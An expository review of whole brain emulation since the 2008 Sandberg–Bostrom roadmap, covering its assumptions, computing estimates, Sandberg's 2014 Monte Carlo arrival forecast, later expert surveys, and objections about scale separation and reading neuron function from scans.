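# Reassessments of whole brain emulation since the 2008 roadmap

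## What the 2008 roadmap meant by emulation and what it assumed

Whole brain emulation is the proposed copying of a particular brain into software that works as the original does. In fiction it is usually called uploading. Ralph Merkle wrote the first careful technical study of it in 1989. People in the field still measure progress against the roadmap in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008).

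Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote the roadmap, worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The institute hosted a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007 on what emulation would require. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name, including John Fiala, who worked on reconstructing brain tissue from microscope images, the economist Robin Hanson, and Kenneth Hayworth, who was helping to develop a machine at Harvard that slices tissue for the microscope. The workshop covered the engineering and left ethics, economics and personal identity for another occasion. The roadmap grew out of a paper circulated before the meeting, and Sandberg and Bostrom called the roadmap "only a first draft".

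Supporters expected emulation to give neuroscience a test bed, offer individuals a kind of backup copy, and transform the economy by making it possible to copy skilled workers. Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, called it the most likely route to artificial intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had one advantage over AI as a research goal, because people could tell how far away it was. They also conceded that some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation would disappear if AI came first. Since 2008, researchers including Sandberg have returned to the questions of when emulation might arrive, how much biological detail it needs, and why anyone should pursue it now.

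### Emulation and simulation

The word emulation comes from computing, where an emulator lets one computer run another's programs by reproducing the other machine's memory contents and how it processes them, but not the currents in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom applied this idea to brains. An emulation gets a system's outputs right by reproducing, at a chosen level of detail, the internal causes and effects behind them, while a simulation can match those outputs by any means.

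The 2008 roadmap also defined simulation and emulation formally. Suppose a system's state *x* changes by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), where *I* is the input, and the system's output is *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system, with its own rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it gives the same output, within some tolerance, for the same inputs and starting state. It emulates the first if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

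Requiring an emulation to reproduce a brain's behavior exactly is too strict. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that two copies with a minute initial difference soon diverge. The roadmap therefore suggested a weaker standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated person would then do something the original might have done, though not exactly what the original would have done.

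*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2008 distinction and illustrates it with a large language model (a program that learns to produce text from examples) trained only on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

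A diary holds far too little information to specify its writer's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom had made the same point about recording everything a person sees and does. They estimated that a lifetime of such recording would hold under 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, while the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths distributed among 10²² possible pairs of neurons. Unless the wiring follows some compact rule, specifying which pair each connection joins takes more than 25 bits, so the wiring alone requires more information than the recording holds.

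The 2008 roadmap aimed for what it called individual brain emulation, in which the emulation's activity is more like the original brain's than any other's, and most memories and skills are intact. If the brain came from a pet, its owner should recognise the animal. The roadmap also listed more ambitious criteria, such as conscious experience and being the same person as the original, but set them aside as too poorly understood to plan for.

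### Scanning, translating, running

The roadmap predicts that the first emulations will come from dead brains that technicians have frozen or chemically fixed and then cut up. A living brain moves with every heartbeat and breath, and X-rays strong enough to show the necessary detail would harm it. The scan must capture, above all, neurons (nerve cells) and synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another). The roadmap's estimates allow for about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses in a human brain.

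The thinnest nerve fibres are around 50 nanometres across, too fine for an ordinary light microscope. Electron microscopy, which uses a beam of electrons instead of light, can resolve them. At the resolution the workshop settled on, 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, an image of a human brain would contain more than 10²¹ points. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a thousand slicing machines, each ten times faster than Hayworth's prototype, would need three and a half years to cut up the brain. A thousand microscopes with a thousand beams each would then need almost four years to image it, if only a tenth of the tissue needed full resolution. No such microscopes existed, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought they could be built within ten years.

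Next, software has to align the images, trace each cell from slice to slice and find the synapses. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. In 2008 people still did most of the tracing by hand, which took one to two hours per cubic micrometre. A human brain has a volume of more than 10¹⁵ cubic micrometres.

Even so, the roadmap identified a harder problem than tracing. A connectome leaves out how strongly each synapse acts and how each neuron responds to its inputs, so these have to be inferred from a scan of dead tissue. The roadmap called this the least understood issue in the translation step. For example, "silent" synapses lack a membrane receptor that working synapses have, yet the two look the same under the electron microscope. Even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons had been mapped by 1986, biologists still lacked detailed measurements of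 the cells' electrical behavior more than twenty years later.

Running the model requires a computer, and the emulated brain also needs a virtual or robotic body and surroundings, because people deprived of sensation or movement start to show mental deficits within days. "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" estimated that simulating the body and surroundings would take a tiny fraction of the computing needed for the brain. It also predicted some amnesia, because the scan would not capture anything the brain held only as ongoing activity and had not yet built into its structure.

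### What had to be true

Sandberg and Bostrom listed the assumptions behind whole brain emulation, some of which are much riskier than others. Physicalism, the view that everything about the mind depends on physical facts, carries little risk. They called it "convenient but not necessary", since some rival theories would also let a mind appear in an emulation. Making software that only behaves like the person requires no strong metaphysical claim. A conscious emulation requires that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials, and they thought a working emulation would be persuasive evidence for that.

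Computability means that a digital computer can calculate what the brain does, or that any part it cannot calculate makes no difference to behaviour. Two possible complications are that brains are analogue and that neurons may exploit quantum effects, but the roadmap rates both "very unlikely" to matter. According to the roadmap, programmers can handle analogue values by adding digits until the rounding error falls below the brain's own noise. It also cites estimates that quantum states in neurons break down about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons act, which would be too fast for neurons to use them.

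The roadmap assumed non-organicism, the idea that scientists must understand the brain's parts and how they interact, but not the whole. With a full inventory of the parts and the rules by which each changes from moment to moment, a team could copy a brain without learning how it produces intelligence. But the roadmap granted that the team would need some grasp of function to know which data to collect and to tell whether the copy works.

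The roadmap also assumed that the brain's components are tractable, meaning that scientists can understand them well enough to model them accurately, and that the simulation is tractable, meaning that somebody can build a computer able to run it. Modeling smaller parts makes the first assumption easier to satisfy and the second harder. The physics of small parts is better understood than the workings of a whole brain region, but there are vastly more small parts to compute.

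Brain-centredness is the assumption that emulating the brain and some of the body is enough. The spinal cord complicates this because it does some learning of its own. An emulation with a generic cord might need months of subjective time to relearn how to move. The roadmap's answer was that a team could scan the cord as well, since it has only about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain.

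The project depends on the remaining assumption, scale separation, which is that below some level of detail a simpler description can replace the brain's workings without loss. Lasers have this property because physicists can predict how the beam behaves without following each atom. Computers have it too, because an engineer can reason about bits and ignore the currents. Turbulent fluids lack it because the smallest eddies affect the largest.

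In a brain the cut-off might lie at the synapse, with a few numbers replacing its chemistry. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* does not claim to know that it lies there, or that brains have a cut-off at all. It mentions experiments in which stimulating a single neuron influenced a sensory decision, so small disturbances do sometimes grow. These experiments are evidence against models that lump neurons together, but they leave open whether anything smaller than a neuron matters. If no usable cut-off exists, according to the roadmap, whole brain emulation is infeasible. It proposes testing for a cut-off by modelling the same small piece of nervous system at several levels of detail and comparing each model with the real thing.

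### Levels of detail and the computing they need

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels that Fiala had brought to the workshop to describe where the cut-off might lie. Each level is defined by the finest feature a model represents. For most levels, they estimated how many arithmetic operations per second it would take to emulate a human brain in real time, and the earliest year in which one million dollars would buy a machine that fast.

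| Level | Finest feature in the model | Operations per second | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstract information processing, as in classic AI | no estimate | – | – |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | no estimate | – | – |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Individual neurons firing, and the state of their synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
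| 5 | Electrical behaviour of small compartments within each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules in each compartment | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Where in the cell those complexes sit | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |
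| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate | – | – |

An informal poll at the workshop produced a rough consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Fiala thought that level 4 was the coarsest that could capture an individual, and that a full account of what goes on inside neurons probably needs level 6 or finer. These were informed guesses by people who had come to discuss how to build an emulation, and the roadmap offers no experiment that settles which level is needed.

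The figures come from simple multiplication. For level 6, the roadmap counts 10¹⁶ compartments with 100 substances in each, allows a thousand operations per substance per time step, and assumes ten thousand steps a second, which gives 10²⁵ operations a second. (The inputs printed for level 4 seem to multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸.) The roadmap treats errors of this size as minor, since a factor of ten moves the date by only about five years. The choice of level matters much more. Going from level 4 to level 6 adds 25 years on the supercomputer trend and 45 on the other.

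The two columns of years differ because computing power per dollar had been growing tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. The roadmap assumed both rates would continue. It projected that memory would be less of a constraint, with a million dollars buying enough for levels 4 and 5 by 2019 and for level 6 by 2029.

From this the roadmap drew what it called a rough conclusion, that "if electrophysiological models are enough, full human brain emulations should be possible before ..." On the supercomputer trend, a million dollars would buy a machine able to run an electrophysiological model (level 5) in 2033. On the ordinary trend, it would not buy one until 2068, and only a project with a billion dollars to spend on the machine would have one by mid-century, in about 2049.

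Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when enough computing power would be available for emulation at a given level of detail and on a given budget, assuming the trends in computing held. They had no comparable trend for working out how neurons behave from a scan, and they said that fields like this, with few researchers and little commercial funding, were the hardest to forecast. They still guessed that computing power and funding for large scanning facilities were the most likely constraints on emulation. They did not give a probability that emulation would arrive by a particular year, or at all. Sandberg did not attempt that until a 2014 model.

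## When emulation might arrive: Sandberg's 2014 model and later estimates

To get a date from the 2008 table, a reader has to choose a level of detail, a budget and a computing trend. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) ran a simulation that made these choices at random, calculated when emulation would arrive, and repeated the process many times. The share of runs in which emulation has arrived by a given year estimates the probability of its arrival by then. Sandberg revised the paper twice, and the third version, numbered 1.2, has the fullest results.

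### How the model works

Sandberg reasoned that emulation needs a fast enough computer, a project that can afford it, a way to scan a whole brain in the necessary detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. Each run boils these down to three dates, and emulation arrives on the latest of them:

*T*(arrival) = max[*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience)]

Sandberg's model calculates the hardware date from three random draws. The first is the level of detail, drawn from a bell curve with a spread of about one level. The curve is centred on detailed electrophysiological models, which the 2007 workshop had thought most likely. The level of detail determines how many operations per second the computer must perform, *C*. The second draw is the computer's budget, *B*, between $1 million and $1 billion. Sandberg made the logarithm of the budget uniform, so a budget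 of $1 million to $10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.

The third draw is a future path for computing power per dollar, *M*(*t*). Sandberg drew points at random from a published set of historical data on computing power, allowing repeats, until he had as many as the original set. He then fitted an S-shaped curve to them, so that *M*(*t*) eventually levels off. Each run therefore has its own version of Moore's law, the exponential growth in computing power for a given price. The hardware date is the first year in which *M*(*t*) × *B* reaches *C*. In 2100, the middle 90% of the curves range from about 10⁹ to 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second per dollar.

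The other two dates share a starting point sometime in the thirty years after 2014. Sandberg knew that several laboratories were already mapping small pieces of brain, but his starting point is the shift from that exploratory work to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. More than a decade later, the field still looks exploratory. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* puts it at a few hundred researchers worldwide, scattered across academic laboratories.

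Scanning takes an average of ten years from the start, with a standard deviation of ten, and the model makes any negative draw positive. Sandberg thought of scanning as engineering, comparable to sequencing the human genome. For neuroscience he used a much wider distribution, with a standard deviation of thirty years, and admitted that there was probably no good way to estimate how long it would take. Past projects could offer a guide, but nobody will know which of them the problem resembles until much of the work is done.

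In an invented run, the model draws level 5 on the roadmap's scale of detail, which requires 10²² operations per second. With a budget of $100 million, the project needs 10¹⁴ operations per second per dollar, which this run's computing curve reaches in 2058. Serious research starts in 2030. Scanning takes 12 years and is ready in 2042, while neuroscience takes 25 and is ready in 2055. Hardware is therefore the bottleneck, and emulation arrives in 2058. With a budget of $1 billion, the same project would need only 10¹³ operations per second per dollar, which the curve might reach in 2053. Neuroscience would then be the bottleneck, and emulation would arrive in 2055, three years earlier.

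The model has some gaps. It sets no budget for scanning, and it counts only emulations that run in real time, although a slower one could be finished earlier. It also ignores the cost of electricity, which might matter a good deal because Sandberg calculated that most of the emulations in his runs would use far more energy than a living brain, and a few would use more than the world's electricity production at the time.

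### What the 2064 figure means

Sandberg ran his model 100,000 times. Among the runs in which emulation arrived at all, it arrived by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three quarters. It arrived before 2040 in only 2.4%.

In another 20% of runs, emulation never arrived because computing levelled off before any project could afford a big enough machine. The 2064 median is a conditional arrival date because it leaves out these runs. Half of the remaining 80% have an emulation by 2064, which is about 40% of all runs. The same calculation gives 20% by 2053 and 60% by 2080, so the year by which half of all runs succeed falls between 2064 and 2080.

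Even the 40% applies only if, as Sandberg took for granted, the roadmap's key assumptions hold and neuroscientists eventually learn to interpret a scan. Otherwise there will be no emulation, and he thought nobody could estimate the probability of that. He also warned against reading the 20% as a serious estimate of the chance that emulation is impossible.

Hardware came last in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg cared about the order because it affects how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and everyone can watch the price of a computer able to emulate a human brain fall. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after decades of little apparent progress.

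If the breakthrough in neuroscience or scanning comes late, a great deal of cheap computing could also be available by then. Sandberg measured this by estimating how many emulations $1 million would run when the first one became possible. He took one emulation per million dollars as roughly the point at which emulations could compete with human workers. When hardware is the bottleneck, the number is at most one by definition. In the other runs it was typically below a thousand, but it reached billions or more in extreme cases, where the brain turned out to be unexpectedly simple and computers had improved for decades before the breakthrough. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take these cases.

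People often credit the 2064 date to the wrong document. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field published in April by the research organisation RAND, attributes an "approximately 50 percent probability of WBE by 2064" to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. The roadmap gave no such probability. The date comes from *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), which Oxford University's repository lists as a separate report. The RAND survey also omits the condition attached to the 50% figure. Without that condition, the figure should be 40%, the share of all the model's runs that reached emulation by 2064.

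### How much depends on the computing curve

The first two versions of the paper used an older set of computing data, and version 1.2 keeps the results from that data in an appendix. A second appendix changes only one part of the model, replacing the S-curve with an exponential that never levels off.

| | Version 1.2 | Earlier data | Plain exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
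| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Arrivals before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% | – |
| Runs that never arrive | 20% | 51% | none |
| Share of *all* runs arriving by the median | 40% | about 25% | 50% |
| Last to arrive: hardware | 56% | 32% | nearly always |
| Last to arrive: neuroscience | 35% | 51% | rarely |
| Last to arrive: scanning | 8% | 17% | rarely |

The earlier data produce more early successes, with about 5% of all runs succeeding before 2040, against 2% in version 1.2. But over half the runs with the earlier data fail, so there is no year by which half of all runs have an emulation. The first row alone makes these data look more optimistic because the median excludes failed runs.

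Hardware may be about equally common as an obstacle in both data sets, even though the main bottleneck seems to switch from neuroscience in the earlier data to hardware in version 1.2. The bottleneck percentages for the earlier data can only describe runs that succeeded, since hardware stopped 51% of all runs but is listed as the bottleneck in just 32%. If the percentages for version 1.2 also cover only successful runs, then hardware delayed or prevented emulation in about 65% of all its runs, compared with about 67% for the earlier data.

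If computing power grows exponentially, with no ceiling, every run eventually succeeds, yet the median date is 51 years later than with the S-curve. This is because a single exponential has to fit the whole history of computing, including its slower decades, whereas the S-curve can follow the faster growth after 2000. With the exponential, hardware therefore improves so slowly that it is almost always the last requirement to be met.

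Sandberg wrote that the alternative data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically". This is fair for his conclusion that the chance of emulation could go from negligible to substantial within a few decades, because the middle half of arrivals spans about 27 years in all three cases. It seems too generous for the date. Changing the shape of one curve moved the median by nearly twice that span, so the span badly understates how unsure anyone should be. Sandberg himself said to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt", since the model was in many ways "merely a convolution of given prior distributions, in this case the author's own guesses". The model combines his guesses correctly but can't improve them. Someone with different guesses can use it to see what follows from them.

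Robin Hanson, who had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, applauded the attempt but objected to the S-curve. He was responding to an earlier version with a 2059 median, in which the cost of computing approached a permanent floor by about 2040. In many runs, that floor was too high for emulation ever to be affordable. Hanson could believe that costs would fall more slowly in future, but he found it wildly implausible that they would soon stop falling for good while artificial computing still cost far more than biological computing, which is itself unlikely to be the best possible. He added that a budget that never grows implies an end to economic growth.

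There is some support for the floor, but only at very fine levels of detail. Sandberg found that emulation was unlikely ever to be feasible if it needed detail at roughly the level of a cell's proteins, and using a protein may well always be cheaper than computing what it does. Neither point is a reason to expect computing in general to stop getting cheaper.

Version 1.2 partly addresses Hanson's criticisms. It reports the share of runs that fail, which he had complained was missing, and the newer data reduced that share from 51% to 20%. Sandberg also conceded that the S-curve makes a "pessimistic assumption", because physical limits need not set a minimum price and a rich enough civilisation could spend more. Yet the headline results still use the S-curve, and the budget still stops at $1 billion however late the year. The plain exponential removes the price floor but also discards the recent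 speed-up, so it doesn't test the growth Hanson described, which slows without ever stopping. Sandberg considered joining several exponentials together, but if the curve may bend near the end of the data, it can bend in any direction, so the result depends on the modeller's choice.

Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argued that most such forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies emulation needs, and that one of the others could be slow to develop. In Sandberg's formula, emulation arrives on the latest of several dates, so adding another necessary technology can delay it but never bring it forward. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century (2014)*, which asked whether emulation was plausible by 2063, listed the development of minuscule probes for collecting neural data among its two greatest uncertainties, whereas scanning was the last requirement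 to be met in only 8% of runs of Sandberg's model.

### Dates since 2014

In *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014, Bostrom estimated that the necessary technologies would arrive "by very roughly mid-century", in the words of the online study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. He gave this estimate a wide margin of uncertainty and relied on the 2008 roadmap for it, so it is hardly independent. He was more confident that emulation would not arrive within about fifteen years, because several of the technologies it depends on did not exist yet.

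Sandberg gave a talk on progress since the roadmap at a 2023 workshop in Oxford. The summary of his talk in the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes slow but significant advances and continuing difficulty in interpreting scans of neural tissue. It gives no date for the arrival of emulation, but another speaker discussed uploading a human brain within five years.

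All of these dates come from people with a particular interest in emulation. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked a wider range of neuroscientists, as part of a survey about memory run between August and October 2024. They invited people who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and researchers listed in the programmes of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. In the engram group 33 people replied (a response rate of 12.1%), and in the COSYNE group 279 did (7.3%). About three quarters of those who started the survey finished it.

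The survey defined an emulation much as the roadmap had, and asked for the years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each of three species. These were the median answers:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
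| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Respondents could also answer "never", so these dates, unlike Sandberg's 2064, are not conditional on emulation arriving. They are better compared with all of his runs, and somewhere between 40% and 60% of those have a human emulation by 2075. The median neuroscientist gives it a 10% chance by that year. The 2125 figure is imprecise because respondents had to pick from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Only 10.3% of respondents put the chance of a human emulation ever being achieved below 10%.

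Their answers about memory help to explain the caution. Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly, rather than in molecular or subcellular details. This seems to favor working from a connectome, but when Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked what a scan would have to measure to read out a memory, a majority thought it would need the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. The two answers are compatible, since the strength of a synapse depends partly on its molecules, and a model may not have to simulate every molecule that a scan has to find. Respondents did not agree on which features matter most.

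The survey also asked about a brain preserved under ideal conditions, chemically fixed and then stored at very low temperature. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that such a brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, which suggests two camps. The median estimate for building a whole emulation that reproduced the animal's memories was 40% if researchers had recordings of brain activity only from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had recordings from the animal's own brain cells. So respondents thought that a scan of dead tissue, the roadmap's preferred starting point, would probably not be enough on its own.

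With response rates this low, the people who replied may not be typical. Expertise made little difference to the answers on preserved brains. The engram researchers gave a median 30% chance of decoding memories and the conference group gave 50%, but the gap was not statistically significant. Some respondents described their own answers as "wild speculation".

Experts on digital minds were also cautious in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of forecasts about when computers might have minds of their own. Respondents doubted that emulation would come soon and were unsure it would come at all. If it did, they expected it in the distant future or after AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities). They cited the record of past projects, including the European Human Brain Project (2013–2023), which one respondent thought had missed many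 of its goals. Some also thought that AI could bring emulation forward, which none of the 2014 dates explicitly allow for.

The most optimistic recent estimate comes from researchers who build brain models. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle that helped to map part of the mouse visual cortex, described human emulation as a matter of when rather than if, and "likely a few decades away", but gave no probability. It also reported that scientists expect full emulations of a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly within three to eight years, or by 2034 at the latest. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, yet the median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey did not expect an emulation of even a 302-neuron worm until 2045. The institute thought that emulating a human brain would require something like an entire data centre and an unprecedented amount of money.

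## Whether the 2008 assumptions have held: objections and later evidence

Sandberg defended the roadmap's assumptions to philosophers in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013). The chapter came from an October 2011 conference in Thessaloniki, whose papers Müller (2013) collected in *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*. Sandberg's goal was the same as the roadmap's, a model that reproduces all the relevant behaviour and internal causes of the original brain. He saw no "convincing knock-down arguments" against this goal in the philosophy of mind.

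Whether whole brain emulation is feasible depends largely on which properties of the brain are relevant. If they extend down to single molecules, or if a scan of dead tissue can't reveal them, the project could fail even if no philosophical objection succeeds. It could also fail because nobody can afford to scan a whole brain or because no computer can run the result. Scanning and computing have improved a great deal since 2008, but it is still mostly unknown which biological details matter and whether a scan can reveal how they work.

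### Scale separation

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) asked what an emulation would lack if it copied the brain in no more detail than the connectome. He granted that the mind is physical and thought that anyone able to copy a brain could easily add a body and surroundings, but he had doubts about consciousness and motivation.

Whether an emulation would be conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is right. According to higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the mind has another thought about it. According to global workspace theory, it is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as speech and reasoning. Both theories define consciousness by what mental states do, so an emulation could be conscious. The biological theory, which the philosopher Ned Block defends, ties consciousness to the particular electrical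 and chemical machinery of neurons. If Block is right, an emulation could behave exactly like the original without being conscious.

One of Block's arguments uses an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue then indicates one row, they can name three or four of its letters, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve letters but could report only a few, which is a problem for any theory that equates being conscious with being available to report. Other researchers dispute this reading. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still a live option.

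Mandelbaum's other argument does not depend on Block's theory. A connectome leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond to their inputs. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit, and in *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse. A drug can make someone calm or excited without changing the wiring. Mandelbaum concludes that an upload built from wiring alone might have no motivation, and would then do nothing of its own accord. It might not even have beliefs, because many theories define a belief partly by how it combines with desires to produce action.

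This is a good objection to copying only the wiring, but the 2007 workshop had already favoured more detail than that. Even level 4 includes the state of each synapse, and level 6 tracks small molecules, so neuromodulators are a reason to expect that emulation will need level 6 or finer. Mandelbaum thinks that going below the neuron gives up non-organicism, the assumption that understanding the parts is enough. That seems wrong, because a more detailed model still relies on understanding the parts, though he is right that modelling below the neuron would take more data and computing. The argument about motivation also loses its force against a more detailed copy, because a model that reproduces whatever makes a person get up and start work will do the same, whether or not it feels any desire to. More detail would not answer the worry about consciousness, because on Block's view the software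 lacks the right biology however detailed the model is.

David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, argued that an emulation could ignore most of the brain's chemistry. He made the case in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online dialogue with Sandberg and with Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He reasoned that because people react quickly, each neuron must respond even faster, and in that time chemicals can diffuse only about as far as the gap at a synapse. Any signal that goes further must be electrical, and in brain tissue voltage differences exist only across membranes. He concluded that all the information processing in thought depends on membranes and synapses, so a modeller can leave out gene regulation and the scaffolding inside the cell.

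Dalrymple warned against assuming that the shape and wiring of neurons' membranes are enough for emulation. Proteins in the membrane turn chemical signals into electrical ones, shape the resulting pulses and make them die away. He guessed that at least dozens of kinds of these proteins differ enough to matter, and that memories lie largely in the relative densities of receptors at synapses. If he is right, a scan would have to measure the density of each kind of protein across every neuron.

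He put the chance that these proteins would be a blocker at about 70%, and the chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be one at about 30%. Thiergart had pointed out that glia are electrically active and affect how fast neurons conduct signals, so the argument from reaction times doesn't clearly rule them out. Dalrymple agreed that glia might matter, but thought that whatever they compute probably depends on their own membrane proteins, and that a scan would include them anyway. Another participant suspected that glia would add more to an emulation's memory requirements than to its computing requirements, because they seem to work slowly, and complained that they get little research compared with neurons.

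The bigger gap in the argument is that it starts from fast reactions. Readers of the dialogue objected that most useful thinking takes minutes, days or weeks, and may require synapses to change. One imagined uploading an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist just before the exam, with synapses that could no longer change, and guessed that the copy would still do well. Another replied that the medallist had done most of the learning in the months before, and that a copy of the physicist Edward Witten that could not build new knowledge on new knowledge would never write a groundbreaking paper. Dalrymple largely conceded the point, saying that uploads made by any process he knew of "would probably be unable to learn or form memories."

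That falls well short of what most people mean by uploading. Such a copy might pass the roadmap's test at first, with its old memories and skills intact, but its behavior would start to diverge from the original's as soon as the original would have learned something.

There is also direct evidence that slow processes inside neurons matter. A reader of the dialogue noted that *C. elegans* can learn to prefer a new temperature by adjusting the signalling inside a neuron, which takes several hours and requires the cell to make new protein. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) describes how animals learn to avoid a food if they become nauseous a few hours after eating it, but not if the nausea comes within minutes or after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely mechanism in 2015. A new taste starts two molecular processes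 in certain neurons after 15 to 30 minutes, one lasting until about three hours after the taste and the other until about eight. A modeller who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds could not explain these data.

This evidence suggests that an emulation able to learn needs more than wiring and simple neurons, though it doesn't show that brains lack a usable cut-off. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail as a central unresolved question. They name specific proteins, glia, neuromodulators and gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) among the features whose importance is unknown.

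### Reading function from structure

Even if scientists knew which details mattered, they would still have to work out from a scan how each neuron behaves. In principle every neuron is unique, because each has its own arrangement of ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through the membrane. Researchers might therefore learn nothing about one neuron by measuring another. In a passage that appears in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung placed his hope in neuron types, which anatomists can recognise by location and shape. If neurons of one type behave alike, researchers need to measure only a sample of each type.

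Dalrymple doubted that shape would be enough, because learning changes the receptors at individual synapses. He proposed testing this by measuring receptor densities in samples from every brain area and checking whether synapse size and cell type predict them. If they do, a much faster scan that records only shapes would be enough for the rest of the brain. The test requires a method for labelling many kinds of protein at once, which he expected to be the hardest step.

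Byrnes is pessimistic about copying the brain's parts without understanding what they are for. He agrees that the first step is to map a human connectome, with as much extra data as possible. He would then work out how the brain's algorithms function and use that to decide what the scan had missed. The alternative, the roadmap's non-organicism, is to measure how every type of neuron turns inputs into outputs, model each type, connect the models and run them. This is appealing if the brain builds a great many circuits from only a few types of part, but Byrnes suspects that it has about as many odd parts as circuits. One of his examples is a junction in the thalamus where three neurons meet instead of two, and one of them sends its output through the branches that normally receive input.

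His best example is a reflex in nursing mothers. Every few minutes during suckling, neurons in the hypothalamus fire a burst together and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. No synapses or direct electrical links join these cells, and the physiologist Gareth Leng and others spent about twenty years trying to work out how they synchronise. In their 2008 model, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks describe as inputs, and these chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue. A connectome would not show this. Leng and his colleagues also knew exactly which behaviour they wanted to explain, whereas a team assembling a brain from its parts may not know what a given circuit is supposed to do, and so won't know which missing detail is to blame when its model fails.

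Byrnes also quotes *The Idea of the Brain*, a history of neuroscience, on the circuit that controls a lobster's stomach. The circuit has only a few dozen neurons, and biologists have long known how they connect, yet decades of recordings and computer modelling have not fully explained how it works. The same neuron can behave quite differently in different lobsters. Byrnes had not checked the book's account.

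*C. elegans* is the hardest case for the view that a wiring diagram is nearly enough to emulate a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten connectomes of individual worms in addition to the 1986 map. Models that include the worm's body and surroundings now reproduce some particular behaviours, such as basic movement, but no model does everything the worm does. Computing power cannot be the obstacle, because the worm has so few neurons.

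The worm may still be weaker evidence than it looks. Thiergart noted that few people have worked on emulating it, and with little money. Byrnes, who admits he does not know the worm research well, told a commenter that Dalrymple had worked on worm uploading and was still hopeful about uploading humans. Recordings are also poor, and even the best cover only about half of the worm's neurons at once, so modellers have had a good map of the cells but rather little information about what they do.

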